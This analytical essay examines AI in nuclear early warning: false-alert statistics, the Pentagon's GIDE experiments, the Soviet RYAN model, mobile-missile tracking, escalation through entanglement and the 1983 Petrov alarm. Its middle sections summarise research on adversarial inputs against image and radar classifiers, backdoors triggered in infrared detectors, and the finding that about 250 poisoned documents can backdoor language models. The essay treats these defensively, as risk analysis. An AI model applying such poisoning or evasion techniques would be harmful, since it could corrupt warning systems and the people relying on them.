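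The choice of target sometimes helps show whether hackers are spying or preparing an attack. In February 2024, American agencies concluded that a Chinese hacking group known as Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt US infrastructure, partly because its targets had little value for ordinary spying. But the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years, so its presence was evidence that China could disrupt them but gave almost no indication of when it might.

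Destructive attacks are less ambiguous but may come too late to help. Russian hackers disabled thousands of Viasat satellite modems about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

Two months after the invasion, VanHerck told the Defense Writers Group that Russian cyber activity in the United States looked like preparation of a potential battlefield, while Russian bomber flights were within historical norms. Whether a warning program raised an alert would have depended on how much weight it gave cyber intrusions relative to bomber flights. VanHerck also warned that officials must establish who was responsible before calling a cyber incident an attack, or they could escalate a crisis by mistake. Attribution can take days or weeks, which uses up the time pre-launch warning is supposed to provide.

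### How many alerts would be real

Even a good monitor would produce mostly false alerts, because real preparations for nuclear war are so rare. Suppose a monitor gives one verdict a day and wrongly reports preparations on 1 percent of quiet days, or about 3.7 times a year. If real preparations come once in 20 years and the monitor catches 90 percent of them, it gives an average of 0.045 true alerts a year. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alert is real is

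$$\frac{0.045}{0.045 + 3.65} \approx 1.2\%$$

or about 1 in 80. An officer on a three-year posting would see about 11 false alerts and have roughly a 13 percent chance of ever seeing a true one.

Such an alert is still useful because it raises the chance that preparations have begun from about 1 in 7,300 on an ordinary day to 1 in 80, which is enough to justify another satellite pass. If that pass confirms 90 percent of real alerts and only 5 percent of false ones, about 18 percent of confirmed alerts would be real. The two steps together would catch only 81 percent of preparations.

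That improvement depends on the second look being independent of the first, which is harder to achieve here than in launch warning. If launchers leave for an exercise, intercepted radio traffic and satellite images will both correctly show that they have gone. Concluding that they left to prepare an attack would still be wrong, and more sensors tracking the same movement can't correct that error.

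Adding more indicators has the same weakness. Suppose four indicators each look abnormal on 5 percent of peaceful days. If they were independent, all four would look abnormal on the same day about once in 440 years. But a large exercise can make launchers, submarines, bombers and radio traffic all look abnormal at once. Two such exercises a year would produce this coincidence nearly 900 times as often as the calculation predicts. A program that treated the four as separate evidence would therefore give its most confident and most mistaken warnings during exercises.

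### The claim of "days" of warning

The best-known public claim for AI in pre-launch warning comes from the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), which NORAD and Northern Command began in December 2020. The first, a digital table-top exercise with several other commands, including Strategic Command, tested AI alerts about threatening military movements, according to Air University's *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment*. The second, in March 2021, included all 11 US combatant commands, which run military operations by region or specialty. AFCEA's *NORTHCOM and NORAD Send Demand Signal to the Defense Department* reported that this experiment tested three software aids, Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia, in a scenario with two powerful adversaries.

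The third experiment ran from 8 to 15 July 2021 and had three stages. Only the first focused on earlier warning. The second dealt with supply-line disruptions, such as the loss of the Panama Canal, and the third used software to suggest military responses. Breaking Defense reported that officers used one tool to merge radar data, another to combine sensor feeds with sources such as social media, and a shared three-dimensional map.

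VanHerck then told reporters that the software could give days of notice, "not minutes and hours." The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists the software's data sources as existing satellites, radar, undersea sensors, cyber capabilities and intelligence. VanHerck did not explain what the cyber data contained or how much it contributed.

Much of the experiment is classified, according to the Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021). The public accounts do not report how many alerts the software gave, how many were false, or how soon analysts would have noticed the same events without it. They also do not define the moment from which VanHerck was counting the days. His claim is a senior commander's judgement of a system he was urging the Pentagon to adopt.

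Part of the claim is plausible, though, because VanHerck said that the experiment used no new information, only data that analysts had previously examined late or not at all. If an image waits three days for an analyst, software that processes it immediately can save those three days but no more. Analysts presumably look at images of Russian and Chinese nuclear bases sooner than images of an ordinary depot, so AI would save less time on the sites that matter most for nuclear warning.

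### A test on events that had already happened

In March 2021, Russia surprised American officials by massing troops near Ukraine. NORAD and Northern Command later tested what would have happened if someone had combined the available imagery, intercepted signals and commercial data on normal activity. VanHerck said that August that the combined data would have given three days' warning of the troop movements, Defense Daily reported.

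In July, VanHerck had given Breaking Defense the same three-day figure, for the same Russian movements, as part of a "hypothetical scenario". The commands may have run the test in the weeks that followed, or he may have been cautiously describing a test they had already completed. Nobody has published the method.

Hindsight makes this kind of test too easy. The testers knew that something had happened, where, and roughly when. They could choose the relevant roads and bases from thousands of candidates, and set the alarm threshold low enough to catch the first movements. An analyst in February 2021 would have had to watch every other region too, without knowing which of many small changes mattered. The same threshold might have given dozens of false alerts elsewhere, but a test of one known event would not include them. Even a fair test of one event would be weak evidence, because one success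 in one attempt is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The test also measured warning of troop movements, not of an attack. After a first build-up, Russia announced a withdrawal in April 2021, then built up its forces again that autumn and invaded in February 2022. Detecting both build-ups perfectly would not have shown which one would end in war.

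A fairer test would fix the software and its threshold in advance, run it on several years of stored data from many regions, and count every alert. The people running it would not know when the important events occurred. The sample should include both build-ups that ended quietly and ones that led to fighting.

### Later experiments

VanHerck said in July 2021 that the software was ready to field "tomorrow". In April 2022, after a fourth experiment, he told the Defense Writers Group that he still did not have the AI he needed to give leaders more time. Both statements could be true if the software worked but the Pentagon was slow to buy it, which was VanHerck's main complaint.

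The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) took over the experiments in 2022 and began running them roughly every quarter. Warning became less prominent. GAO counted twelve events by April 2025 and listed their aims as cooperation between commands, finding and attacking targets, and sharing data with allies. Officials reported benefits in targeting and logistics. US Central Command, for example, said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. GAO found lessons from the experiments were not reaching many of the people who could use them.

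In March 2025, CDAO announced GIDE X, a set of smaller experiments to fix technical problems between the main events, Perez reported in MeriTalk. The thirteenth main experiment, in April, included generative AI tools from several companies, but a defence official would not tell DefenseScoop which companies had made them or what they did (*CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes behind with Indo-Pacom*, 2025). The official said a fourteenth would take place during exercises in the Pacific. In July 2026, CDAO's *CJADC2* page still described the series as quarterly. None of these accounts gives a new figure for days of warning or any rate of false alerts, so the public case for "days" still rests on VanHerck's statements from 2021 and 2022.

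### RYAN, the Soviet warning model

The Soviet Union tried to build a pre-launch warning system decades earlier. In 1981, Soviet intelligence began watching for signs of a surprise American nuclear attack under a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. The KGB ran the programme with East Germany's foreign intelligence service until 1989. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces 233 pages of translated East German records on RYAN.

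RYAN combined reports from spies with a computer model. The main American source on the model is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review partly declassified in 2015. The board found that Soviet leaders were "highly dependent on a computer model" (quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*). The model weighted more than 40,000 items of military, political and economic data.

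According to the board, the program scored Soviet power against American power, which was fixed at 100. KGB specialists considered the country safe at 60 and preferred 70. By 1984, the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the armed forces would tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

This score measured the balance of power, not preparations for an attack. Its designers assumed that the United States would become more likely to strike as its lead grew, so a weak Soviet economy could bring the system closer to raising an alarm even if no American bomber had moved. They had no record of nuclear attacks to check this assumption against, so they chose factors that Soviet officials thought had been decisive in the Second World War. A modern system with much better data could still make the mistake of treating a rival's growing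 lead as a sign of attack.

The spies' work for RYAN was closer to VanHerck's parking-lot example. In February 1983, Moscow sent its London station instructions that the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky later published with the historian Christopher Andrew in *Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions* (1991). Officers were to learn the normal number of cars and lit windows at important government buildings and watch for changes. They were also to monitor the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid. By November 1984, the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive has published in translation.

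Gordievsky recalled that officers in London sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them, and that these reports then increased Moscow's alarm. Automatic counting would remove some of this pressure, but it would not help if an anxious headquarters still chose and weighted the indicators.

Historians disagree about how much the computer influenced events. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the program to 1979. Yet *Deputy Minister Markus Wolf, Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts* (Wolf, 1984) records that KGB experts were still presenting a new early-detection system to East German colleagues in August 1984. One reading of the East German files is that RYAN became operational only in 1984, if it ever fully did. If so, the computer could not have driven the Soviet war scare of 1983. There is much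 stronger evidence that Soviet intelligence was collecting indicators by then.

### When one side's precaution is the other's warning

Soviet fear was at its height when NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in November 1983 that practised the release of nuclear weapons. In response, the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. An American intelligence analysis quoted by the National Security Archive described the response as "a high level of Soviet military activity".

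Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity, which was now a warning indicator for the Americans, and advised against raising the American alert level. The advisory board later judged that American officers had made the right choice by instinct, without knowing how frightened Soviet leaders might be. Raising the alert would have given Soviet observers fresh evidence that the exercise was a cover for an attack.

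Whether Soviet leaders really expected an attack is still disputed. American intelligence estimates in 1984 played down the danger. The 1990 board concluded instead that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), a CIA study, also concluded that the fear was closer to genuine than to propaganda.

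The danger depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side answers a rise in the other's readiness with a rise $k$ times as large. The successive steps are then

$$1,\; k,\; k^2,\; k^3,\; \dots$$

The reactions die away if $k$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Perroots's advice amounted to a $k$ close to zero. Better monitoring does not necessarily change $k$, but it shortens the time between steps. If each side needs two days to notice and respond, six steps take 12 days. At two hours a step, they take 12 hours, which leaves diplomats much less time to intervene.

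A reporter asked VanHerck in 2021 whether AI warning could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He answered that it would do the opposite, because leaders who learn of a threat late have fewer options and may have to escalate. With days of notice, they could telephone the other government, send a public message or move forces to deter it. This argument is reasonable for telephone calls, which do not look like preparations for war. It is much weaker for moving forces, because the other side would detect the movement and might have started its own activity only as a precaution.

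### Tracking mobile missiles

This problem is most serious for mobile launchers, because knowing where they are helps both with warning and with destroying them. Countries put missiles on trucks so that an enemy can't find and destroy them all in a first strike. Reuters reported in June 2018 that the Pentagon was funding secret research into using AI to anticipate launches and track mobile missiles, with a pilot project on North Korea. The Trump administration had proposed $83 million for one of these programmes in the next budget. Public sources do not establish how well any of them works.

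Some analysts expect better tracking to make deterrence more stable. If a government can check that an opponent's launchers are still in garrison, it has less reason to fear a surprise attack or to act on a doubtful alarm. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND study by Geist and Lohn (2018), reports that some experts hoped more accurate intelligence would reduce miscalculation in this way. Satellites gave this kind of reassurance in Cold War arms control, when each side used them to count the other's missiles.

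Others at the same workshops feared the reverse. A country that thinks its launchers are visible may worry about losing them all in a first strike. It could respond by dispersing them earlier in a crisis, letting local commanders fire them, or adopting launch on warning. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons have already made nuclear forces much easier to destroy than most people assume. On this view, tracking launchers is dangerous even if the country doing it wants only warning, because the other side has to plan for the worst.

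The disagreement is partly about how good the tracking has to be. Warning may only require photographing the garrisons every few hours and noticing that half the launchers have left, whereas a first strike requires the current position of every launcher. A truck that drives at 50 kilometres an hour for the 30 minutes of an ICBM's flight could end up anywhere within 25 kilometres of where it started. If roads did not limit its movement and each warhead destroyed launchers within 5 kilometres, the attacker would need at least 25 warheads to cover that area. Tunnels, decoys and camouflage also make continuous tracking harder.

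AI tracking is a greater threat to a small force like North Korea's than to a large one. If software could follow each launcher with 95 percent reliability, independently of the others, it would have a 60 percent chance of following all the launchers in a force of 10. For a force of 100, the chance would be 0.6 percent, and on average five launchers would escape, which might be enough to deter an attack. But the errors might not be independent, because one method that defeats camouflage could expose most of a force at once.

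The tracked country can't easily find out how well the tracking works. The United States would not reveal its success rate, and would find it hard to prove that the system is good enough for warning but too poor for targeting. China or North Korea might therefore react to what it fears the software can do. If it sends its launchers out of garrison early to protect them, that movement will also be one of the main warning signs the software is designed to detect.

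## How false data and attacks can corrupt the combined picture

A government that wants to hide its launchers can also try to mislead the software that searches for them. *The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, 2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes satellite monitoring as a game between hiders and seekers in which AI can help both. The article covers four kinds of attack on image-analysis software. Data poisoning corrupts the examples from which a model learns, and evasion gives a trained model an input designed to mislead it. The other two are forms of theft: data inference recovers the training data, and model extraction copies the model. Theft does not corrupt a warning by itself, but an attacker can practise privately on a copied model.

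The article is about imagery for arms control, and it describes decoys that flood a system with false alarms as a theoretical possibility. A fused warning system also relies on radars, communication links and intelligence reports, so attackers have more ways to interfere with it.

| Route | Where it enters | Likely error | Check most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False signals | At the sensor | Missed attack from jamming; false alarm from imitation | A sensor that relies on different physics |
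| Inputs shaped to mislead a classifier | When software labels an object | Usually a missed or mislabelled object | Physical rules and a second type of sensor |
| Tampered training data | In the developer's archive, perhaps years earlier | Either, sometimes only in rare conditions | Comparison with a sealed copy of the data |
| Intrusion | In links, servers or display software | Either, possibly on many screens at once | A direct feed from each sensor |
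| Planted intelligence | In analysis before any launch | False alarm or false reassurance | Tracing each report to its original source |

An enemy planning a nuclear strike would want to hide it. It would have little reason to fake one, because a false alarm could provoke a real strike on its own territory. Deliberate false alarms are more likely to come from a third party that wants two rivals to fight. An intruder who alters data without understanding the system could also cause a false alarm by accident.

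### False signals at the sensor

An infrared satellite is hard to fool with a fake ICBM launch, because a real missile's plume is so powerful that the simplest convincing substitute may be another rocket. Blinding the satellite would probably be easier, but its operators would soon notice. Radar is easier to fool, since a transmitter can send back signals that resemble echoes.

The two-sensor rule is a strong defence against faked attacks. False radar echoes give off no heat, so the infrared satellites would detect nothing and officers would not treat the attack as confirmed. However, jamming either type of sensor would prevent confirmation of a real attack. Officers would still have the other sensor's report and evidence of interference, but only minutes to interpret them together.

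### Tests of misleading inputs

Researchers have repeatedly fooled classifiers with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to produce a wrong answer. No one has published such a test on an operational missile-warning sensor. The closest evidence comes from aerial photographs, thermal cameras and imaging radar.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested patterns designed to make a detector overlook cars. Adding the patterns to car roofs in digital images cut the detector's score from 56 to 6 out of 100. A random pattern cut it to 20, so simply covering the roof accounted for much of the drop. Woo and Lee then printed the patterns and filmed real cars from 40 to 60 metres up. The detector's confidence fell to between 20 and 75 percent of normal, depending on the light, the car and the layout. The layout that reduced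 confidence most in the digital images was one of the weaker ones outdoors.

Infrared detectors can fail just as badly. In *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026), a detector's score on thermal images of road scenes fell from 81.6 to between 7.6 and 12.7 under five kinds of attack. Ordinary blur and random noise lowered it only to between 52 and 63. In three of the attacks, no pixel changed by more than about 3 percent of the brightness range.

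In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) slightly distorted radar images of ten types of vehicle. The eight classifiers they tested were 96 to 99.7 percent accurate on the original images. On average, the distortions made them misidentify 78.6 percent of the vehicles they had previously identified correctly. The classifiers relied heavily on the ground around each vehicle, which made them more vulnerable to the attack.

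Those distortions existed only in computer files. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, came closer to a physical test by simulating reflectors on and around a vehicle. Reflectors in well-chosen positions fooled a classifier 69.1 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent for randomly placed ones. But the simulation left out some of the ways radar waves bounce between objects, and Lemeire and colleagues note that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack.

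### How well defences held

The most successful defence in these tests was adversarial training, in which developers include misleading examples in the training data. The best version kept the infrared detector's score between 67 and 71 under attack, but lowered its score on normal images from 81.6 to 73.9. That is a serious drawback for a warning system, which has to work every day and may never receive an adversarial example.

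The same approach was less effective on radar images. On one of the classifiers Zhang and colleagues tested, it reduced the attack's success rate from 81.7 to 63.0 percent. Two other defences, adding random noise and compressing the image, left the rate at about 80 percent.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) offers some good news about physical attacks. It tested defences on photographs of 30 printed patterns. Defences that had worked on screen generally worked on the photographs too, although one of the best on screen fell behind several others. The patterns also weakened with distance, and the detector's score recovered from 60 to 85 percent as the camera moved back to 9 metres.

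### How far the results carry over

Distance is the first reason to doubt that these attacks would work on satellites. Woo and Lee's roof pattern measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, it would cover about 11 pixels, too few to show a detailed pattern. A missile plume seen from high orbit has even less detail, and its brightness and path depend mainly on the engine and the trajectory. An attacker can't change those freely and still have a useful missile.

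Many of the tests also gave the attacker full access to the classifier, which a foreign government should not have. But full access may matter less than it seems. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, used one neural network to prepare misleading radar signals, then tested them on others. Across 72 pairings of nine networks, their method raised the average success rate by about 10 percent over the best earlier one. The signals also remained effective after simulated distortion on their way to the receiver. Xing and colleagues work at China's National University of Defense Technology, so at least one military institution is studying the problem, though they have reported only simulations so far.

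This result is another reason not to rely on having separate teams write the satellite and radar classifiers. The physical differences between the sensors give better protection.

The laboratory results apply best to images used for pre-launch warning, where an enemy can choose how a truck or shelter looks, and less well to an ICBM's plume. Warheads and decoys in space are somewhere in between, because an enemy controls their shape and surface but the open tests did not include them.

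### Tampered training data

Attackers can poison data or models long before a crisis. The Israeli security research institute INSS (2026) warns that armed forces increasingly depend on data and models they do not fully control. An analyst may see the effect on a later answer without ever seeing the altered material.

The most worrying attack is a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only under conditions the attacker chooses. *Physical Backdoor* (2024) demonstrated backdoors in thermal infrared detectors, using an object whose temperature could switch the fault on or off. Routine testing would probably miss such a fault because the test data would not contain the trigger.

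Inspecting a sample of the training data is not enough either. Northrop Grumman used about 100,000 tracks to test its false-track filter. If someone altered 0.1 percent of an archive of 100,000 recorded tracks, an inspector who checked 1,000 at random would miss all 100 bad tracks about 37 percent of the time, even if each one were obvious on sight.

A better check is to record a cryptographic fingerprint of each file when it enters the archive, then compare every file with its fingerprint before training. A file that has been changed will no longer match. This does not help if the data were misleading from the start, which can happen because every country controls which of its missile tests foreign satellites can record.

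Systems that use language models to read intelligence reports face a similar risk. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 doctored documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. In the main experiment, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when triggered. Making a model give a false but convincing account of a missile brigade's orders would probably be harder.

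### Intrusion into networks and ground software

An intruder in the ground system can corrupt data that the sensors recorded correctly. A command post could then display hundreds of missiles while the satellites and radars detect none, as happened by accident in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. There is no public record of an intruder causing a false nuclear warning.

Hiding an attack would require a different kind of tampering. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, showed operators recorded readings from normal operation while the machines failed. Similar tampering at a warning centre would make the display look normal during an attack. Operators might notice if the display omitted an unannounced space launch or a new fire, or if it did not match a direct feed from the sensor.

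Military software has often been easier to break into than its owners expected. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), GAO reported that Pentagon testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two testers gained access within an hour and full control within a day. GAO did not name the systems, so this is evidence about military software in general, not about nuclear warning.

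Digital signatures can prove that a message came from a particular radar and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the radar's reading was correct. Provenance records, which list the sources behind an assessment, are also less reliable if the fusion software stores them itself, because an intruder who can change the assessment may also be able to change the records. Keeping them on a separate computer would help.

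### Planted intelligence

False intelligence can change how officers interpret a radar warning without altering the radar data. As the earlier worked example showed, a report from a single sensor is far more convincing if leaders already think an attack is likely. Someone who planted convincing evidence of attack preparations could therefore make a later false alarm much more dangerous.

One false source can also look like many. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an informant known as Curveball invented an account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. According to the Robb-Silberman commission, which investigated the intelligence failure, US defence intelligence circulated almost 100 reports based on his claims. Software that counted each report as independent evidence would have found overwhelming support for his account unless it traced the reports to their shared source.

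Planted evidence can also falsely reassure analysts. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in October 1973, and Israeli analysts took the final preparations for another exercise. Software that learns what is normal from recent data can be misled in the same way. In the parking-lot example, 58 cars gave a $z$ of 3. If the lot had held 58 cars on one day in five in the recent data, the same count would give a $z$ of only about 1.5.

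AI has also made images easier to fake. According to SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, the Tehran Times posted a false satellite picture of a destroyed US radar base in Qatar. A media monitoring group found that it was an altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. Anyone with older images of the Qatari site could have exposed the fake quickly, but a forgery made from an image of the correct site would be harder to detect.

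### Why integration can widen the damage

Each new source gives an attacker another way into the system. If each of Pathfinder's reported 300 feeds had an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupted in a year, the chance of at least one being corrupted would be about 95 percent, compared with about 2 percent for a system with two feeds.

A shared supplier or piece of software can corrupt many feeds in the same way. This is more dangerous than one bad feed among 300, which may not matter much. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American network-software company. About 18,000 customers received the update, including the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads, which said the intruders reached only its business networks. Two warning centres with different sensors, buildings and staff could still fail together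 if both installed the same malicious update. As the earlier calculation showed, even a small amount of shared-cause error removes most of the value of a second report.

Commercial data adds another problem because officers may not know who could have changed an image before they received it. A company that sells satellite images to an armed force may buy its software from others and store its archive on rented computers.

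### The case that more sources make deception harder

The main argument that combining sources protects against false data is that an attacker has to fool all of them consistently. In June 2021, ship-tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship leaving Odesa and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but live webcams showed that both were still in port, H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News. An analyst with only the tracking data would have seen what looked like a dangerous provocation.

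If an attacker had a 20 percent chance of fooling each of five independent sources, the chance of fooling all five would be about 1 in 3,000. Research on self-driving cars gives some support to the idea that combining sources makes a system harder to fool. *COMMIT* (2024) calculated how much interference a detector could provably withstand, and found that combining cameras with laser rangefinders improved the guarantee by 53 percent for one kind of disturbance.

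Software can merge data from several sensors and still depend mostly on one. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five programs that combine camera and radar data. Moderate interference with the camera severely degraded the results, while interference with the radar did much less harm, because the programs relied mainly on the camera. An attacker would only have to fool the sensor the software relies on most. The experiment did not include attacks on the fusion software itself, which would not require fooling any sensor.

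AI can also help find bad feeds. A program can predict what each sensor should report from the others' data, then flag one that drifts, repeats itself or reports impossible motion. Zhou and colleagues recommend these cross-checks, along with separate estimates of each sensor's reliability.

Evidence on detecting altered images is mixed. *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (Zaveri and Maiya, 2026) tested 20 models and found that AI-generated changes and visible patches were fairly easy to recognise. The models had most trouble telling genuine images from those with subtle changes to individual pixels. They also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of manipulation and on images from other collections, so a good test score did not guarantee reliable screening in practice.

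A tamper detector can also produce false alarms. If it checked 300 feeds every minute and wrongly flagged one check in 100,000, it would give about four false flags a day. It might also mistake a real attack for tampering, because data showing hundreds of missiles would be unlike anything the system had received before. Automatically cutting off a suspicious feed would therefore be dangerous. A warning label would let officers compare the feed with data from the other sensors.

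Using more sources probably makes it harder for an outsider to fake an attack, as long as the sources stay independent until an officer can compare them. It gives much less protection against someone who already has access to the software that combines them.

### Entanglement

An attack on a warning system can also cause escalation if leaders misread its purpose, even when the attack introduces no false data. This danger comes from entanglement, the use of the same satellites, radars or networks for both nuclear and conventional missions. American infrared satellites, for example, warn of nuclear attack but also detect conventional missiles and help direct interceptors.

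James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* is the best-known account of the problem. If China attacked US early-warning satellites during a conventional war to help its conventional missiles get past American defences, the United States would also lose part of its nuclear warning. American leaders might then conclude that China was preparing a nuclear strike, a mistake Acton calls "misinterpreted warning".

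Even leaders who understood the attacker's purpose might feel pressure to act. If their plans for limiting the damage of a nuclear war depended on the satellites, they might want to carry out those plans before losing more of them. They might also disperse or prepare their nuclear forces for fear of losing the ability to retaliate.

Official policy offers some support for this. The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead it to consider using nuclear weapons. The means of attack are also improving. A US Defense Intelligence Agency report quoted in *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026) describes Chinese and Russian methods of attacking satellites, from physical destruction to jamming and cyber operations.

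Critics think the danger is smaller than Acton suggests. In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, Wu Riqiang (2022) judged it extremely unlikely that a conventional war between China and the United States would become nuclear by accident. Wu argued that enough Chinese nuclear weapons would survive conventional attacks and that Chinese leaders could probably still communicate with the forces that control them. But Wu was writing about China's fear of losing its weapons, so the paper does not settle how Washington would react to losing its satellites.

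Another reply is that entanglement deters attacks, because a government may leave a satellite alone if hitting it could start a nuclear war. This works only if the attacker knows about the nuclear role and believes that the owner would react strongly. It is least reliable against cyber intrusion, because someone who breaks into a shared network to weaken conventional missile defences may not know that it also carries nuclear warnings. Fusing both missions' data in the same software would make that mistake more likely.

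### The 2024 strikes on Russian warning radars

The drone attack that damaged the Armavir radar site on about 23 May 2024 is the closest thing to a real test of Acton's argument. A few days later, Ukraine sent a drone towards another warning radar, near Orsk, but it is unclear whether that attack did any damage.

The Washington Post reported on 29 May that American officials had told Kyiv they were concerned. One official said that the sites had not supported Russia's war in Ukraine and that Russia might think its nuclear deterrent was under attack. A Ukrainian official replied that Russia used the radars to watch Ukraine's drones and missiles.

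Geometry supports the Ukrainian argument somewhat at Armavir and very little at Orsk. Armavir is about 600 kilometres from Sevastopol, so a radar there facing the right way could detect a ballistic missile near the top of its flight over Crimea, but not a low-flying drone. Orsk is about 1,500 kilometres from territory Ukraine held, so an object over that territory would have to be about 180 kilometres up to clear the horizon, much higher than Ukraine's short-range ballistic missiles flew.

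Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that it mistook the strikes for the start of a nuclear attack. Its 2020 nuclear policy listed attacks on sites needed for nuclear retaliation as possible grounds for nuclear use, and the November 2024 revision kept that condition. The strikes arguably met it, so Russian leaders did not apply it automatically.

That counts against the strongest version of the entanglement argument, but the conditions were fairly favourable. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, most of Russia's warning radars still worked, and Russia was not at war with the United States. American officials had also made their disapproval known. If American missiles had hit several radars during a war between the two countries, Russian officers would have had much better reason to expect a nuclear strike.

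Ukraine has continued to attack radars that detect missiles. It struck one in the Smolensk region in November 2026. Militarnyi's *Russians Turned MRIK-VKO Radar Station Toward Ukraine Before DIU Strike* (2026) reports that Russia had earlier turned this radar towards Ukraine to detect ballistic missiles. The radar may have had no role in nuclear warning. But once a radar is tracking Ukrainian missiles, Ukraine has an ordinary military reason to destroy it, whatever else Russia uses it for.

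## How officers and leaders use the machine's assessment

Software can assess a launch in seconds, but people then read the result off a screen, interpret it and pass it on to a leader by telephone. At each step, someone can catch a mistake the software made or add a new one.

### From the screen to the president

The most detailed public description of American procedure dates from 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* describes three kinds of conference call that officers could hold, each with more senior people than the last.

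- **Missile Display Conference.** The command posts compared what they had detected. They held 1,500 to 2,000 of these a year, and judged that fewer than 100 concerned a possible threat to North America.
- **Threat Assessment Conference.** This call could include the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. It also set off precautions such as launching airborne command posts.
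- **Missile Attack Conference.** This one brought in the president. By 1980 nobody had ever convened one.

Duty officers could check some of the sensor data themselves, but a president can mostly just question the people on the call, who have already condensed what they know into a few words.

In Blair's timeline, the warning teams express their confidence as none, medium or high. Suppose "medium" covered every probability from 10 to 90 percent. The odds of an attack at the top of that range would be 81 times the odds at the bottom, and a president who heard only "medium" could not tell where in the range the estimate fell. Nor would the president know the reason for the rating. Confidence might be medium because two good sensors disagree or because only one sensor is working, and a president would want to ask different questions in each case.

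The form of a verdict can matter more than its content. On 3 June 1980, NORAD quickly gave an "all clear" and later assessed the data as false, but the conference ended only after NORAD issued a formal "no", 29 minutes after the first false display. When the fault returned three days later, a formal "no" ended the conference within four minutes, but Strategic Air Command kept its own alert going for another 13 minutes. Podvig suggests that an option on the officers' checklist for not trusting the display might have helped, and concludes that having a person in the loop guarantees very little.

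### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, checking warnings from the Soviet Union's new infrared satellites. An alarm sounded, and the system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) works out a likely cause from the positions of the satellite, the missile field and the Sun. The satellite on watch was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres up. A line from the satellite through the ICBM field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana pointed straight at the Sun, so high clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the sensor. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep reflected sunlight out, but near the equinox that angle let it in. The next year, the Soviet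 Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the same missile fields from a different direction.

Petrov tried to check the warning. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, readings from other satellites matched it, and bad weather prevented a visual check. The console gave the warning a "3", the highest grade of reliability. This made Petrov more suspicious, because he did not think the system could reach that grade in those conditions. He reported a false alarm, and later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

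The officer privately thought an attack was as likely as not, but he gave his superiors a firm verdict that didn't mention his doubt. The verdict turned out to be correct.

It is less clear what Petrov's report prevented. Forden and colleagues think the computer may have sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov recalled people there calling him for information. Any decision to retaliate would have had to go through the warning system's headquarters, the General Staff and the Soviet leader. Chatham House adds that Soviet policy was probably to launch under attack and not on warning alone. Confirming the alarm would have been very dangerous in such a tense year, but it would not have launched any missiles by itself.

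### What Petrov knew

A modern fused system could include some of the evidence Petrov used, but not all of it.

| Petrov's reason for doubt | Could a fused system include it? |
|---|---|
| Five missiles were too few for a first strike | Yes, but an enemy who learned the rule could exploit it |
| They all came from one base | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Radar had detected nothing | Yes, and it could calculate when radar should detect something |
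| The satellites were new and unreliable | Only if developers entered realistic failure rates |
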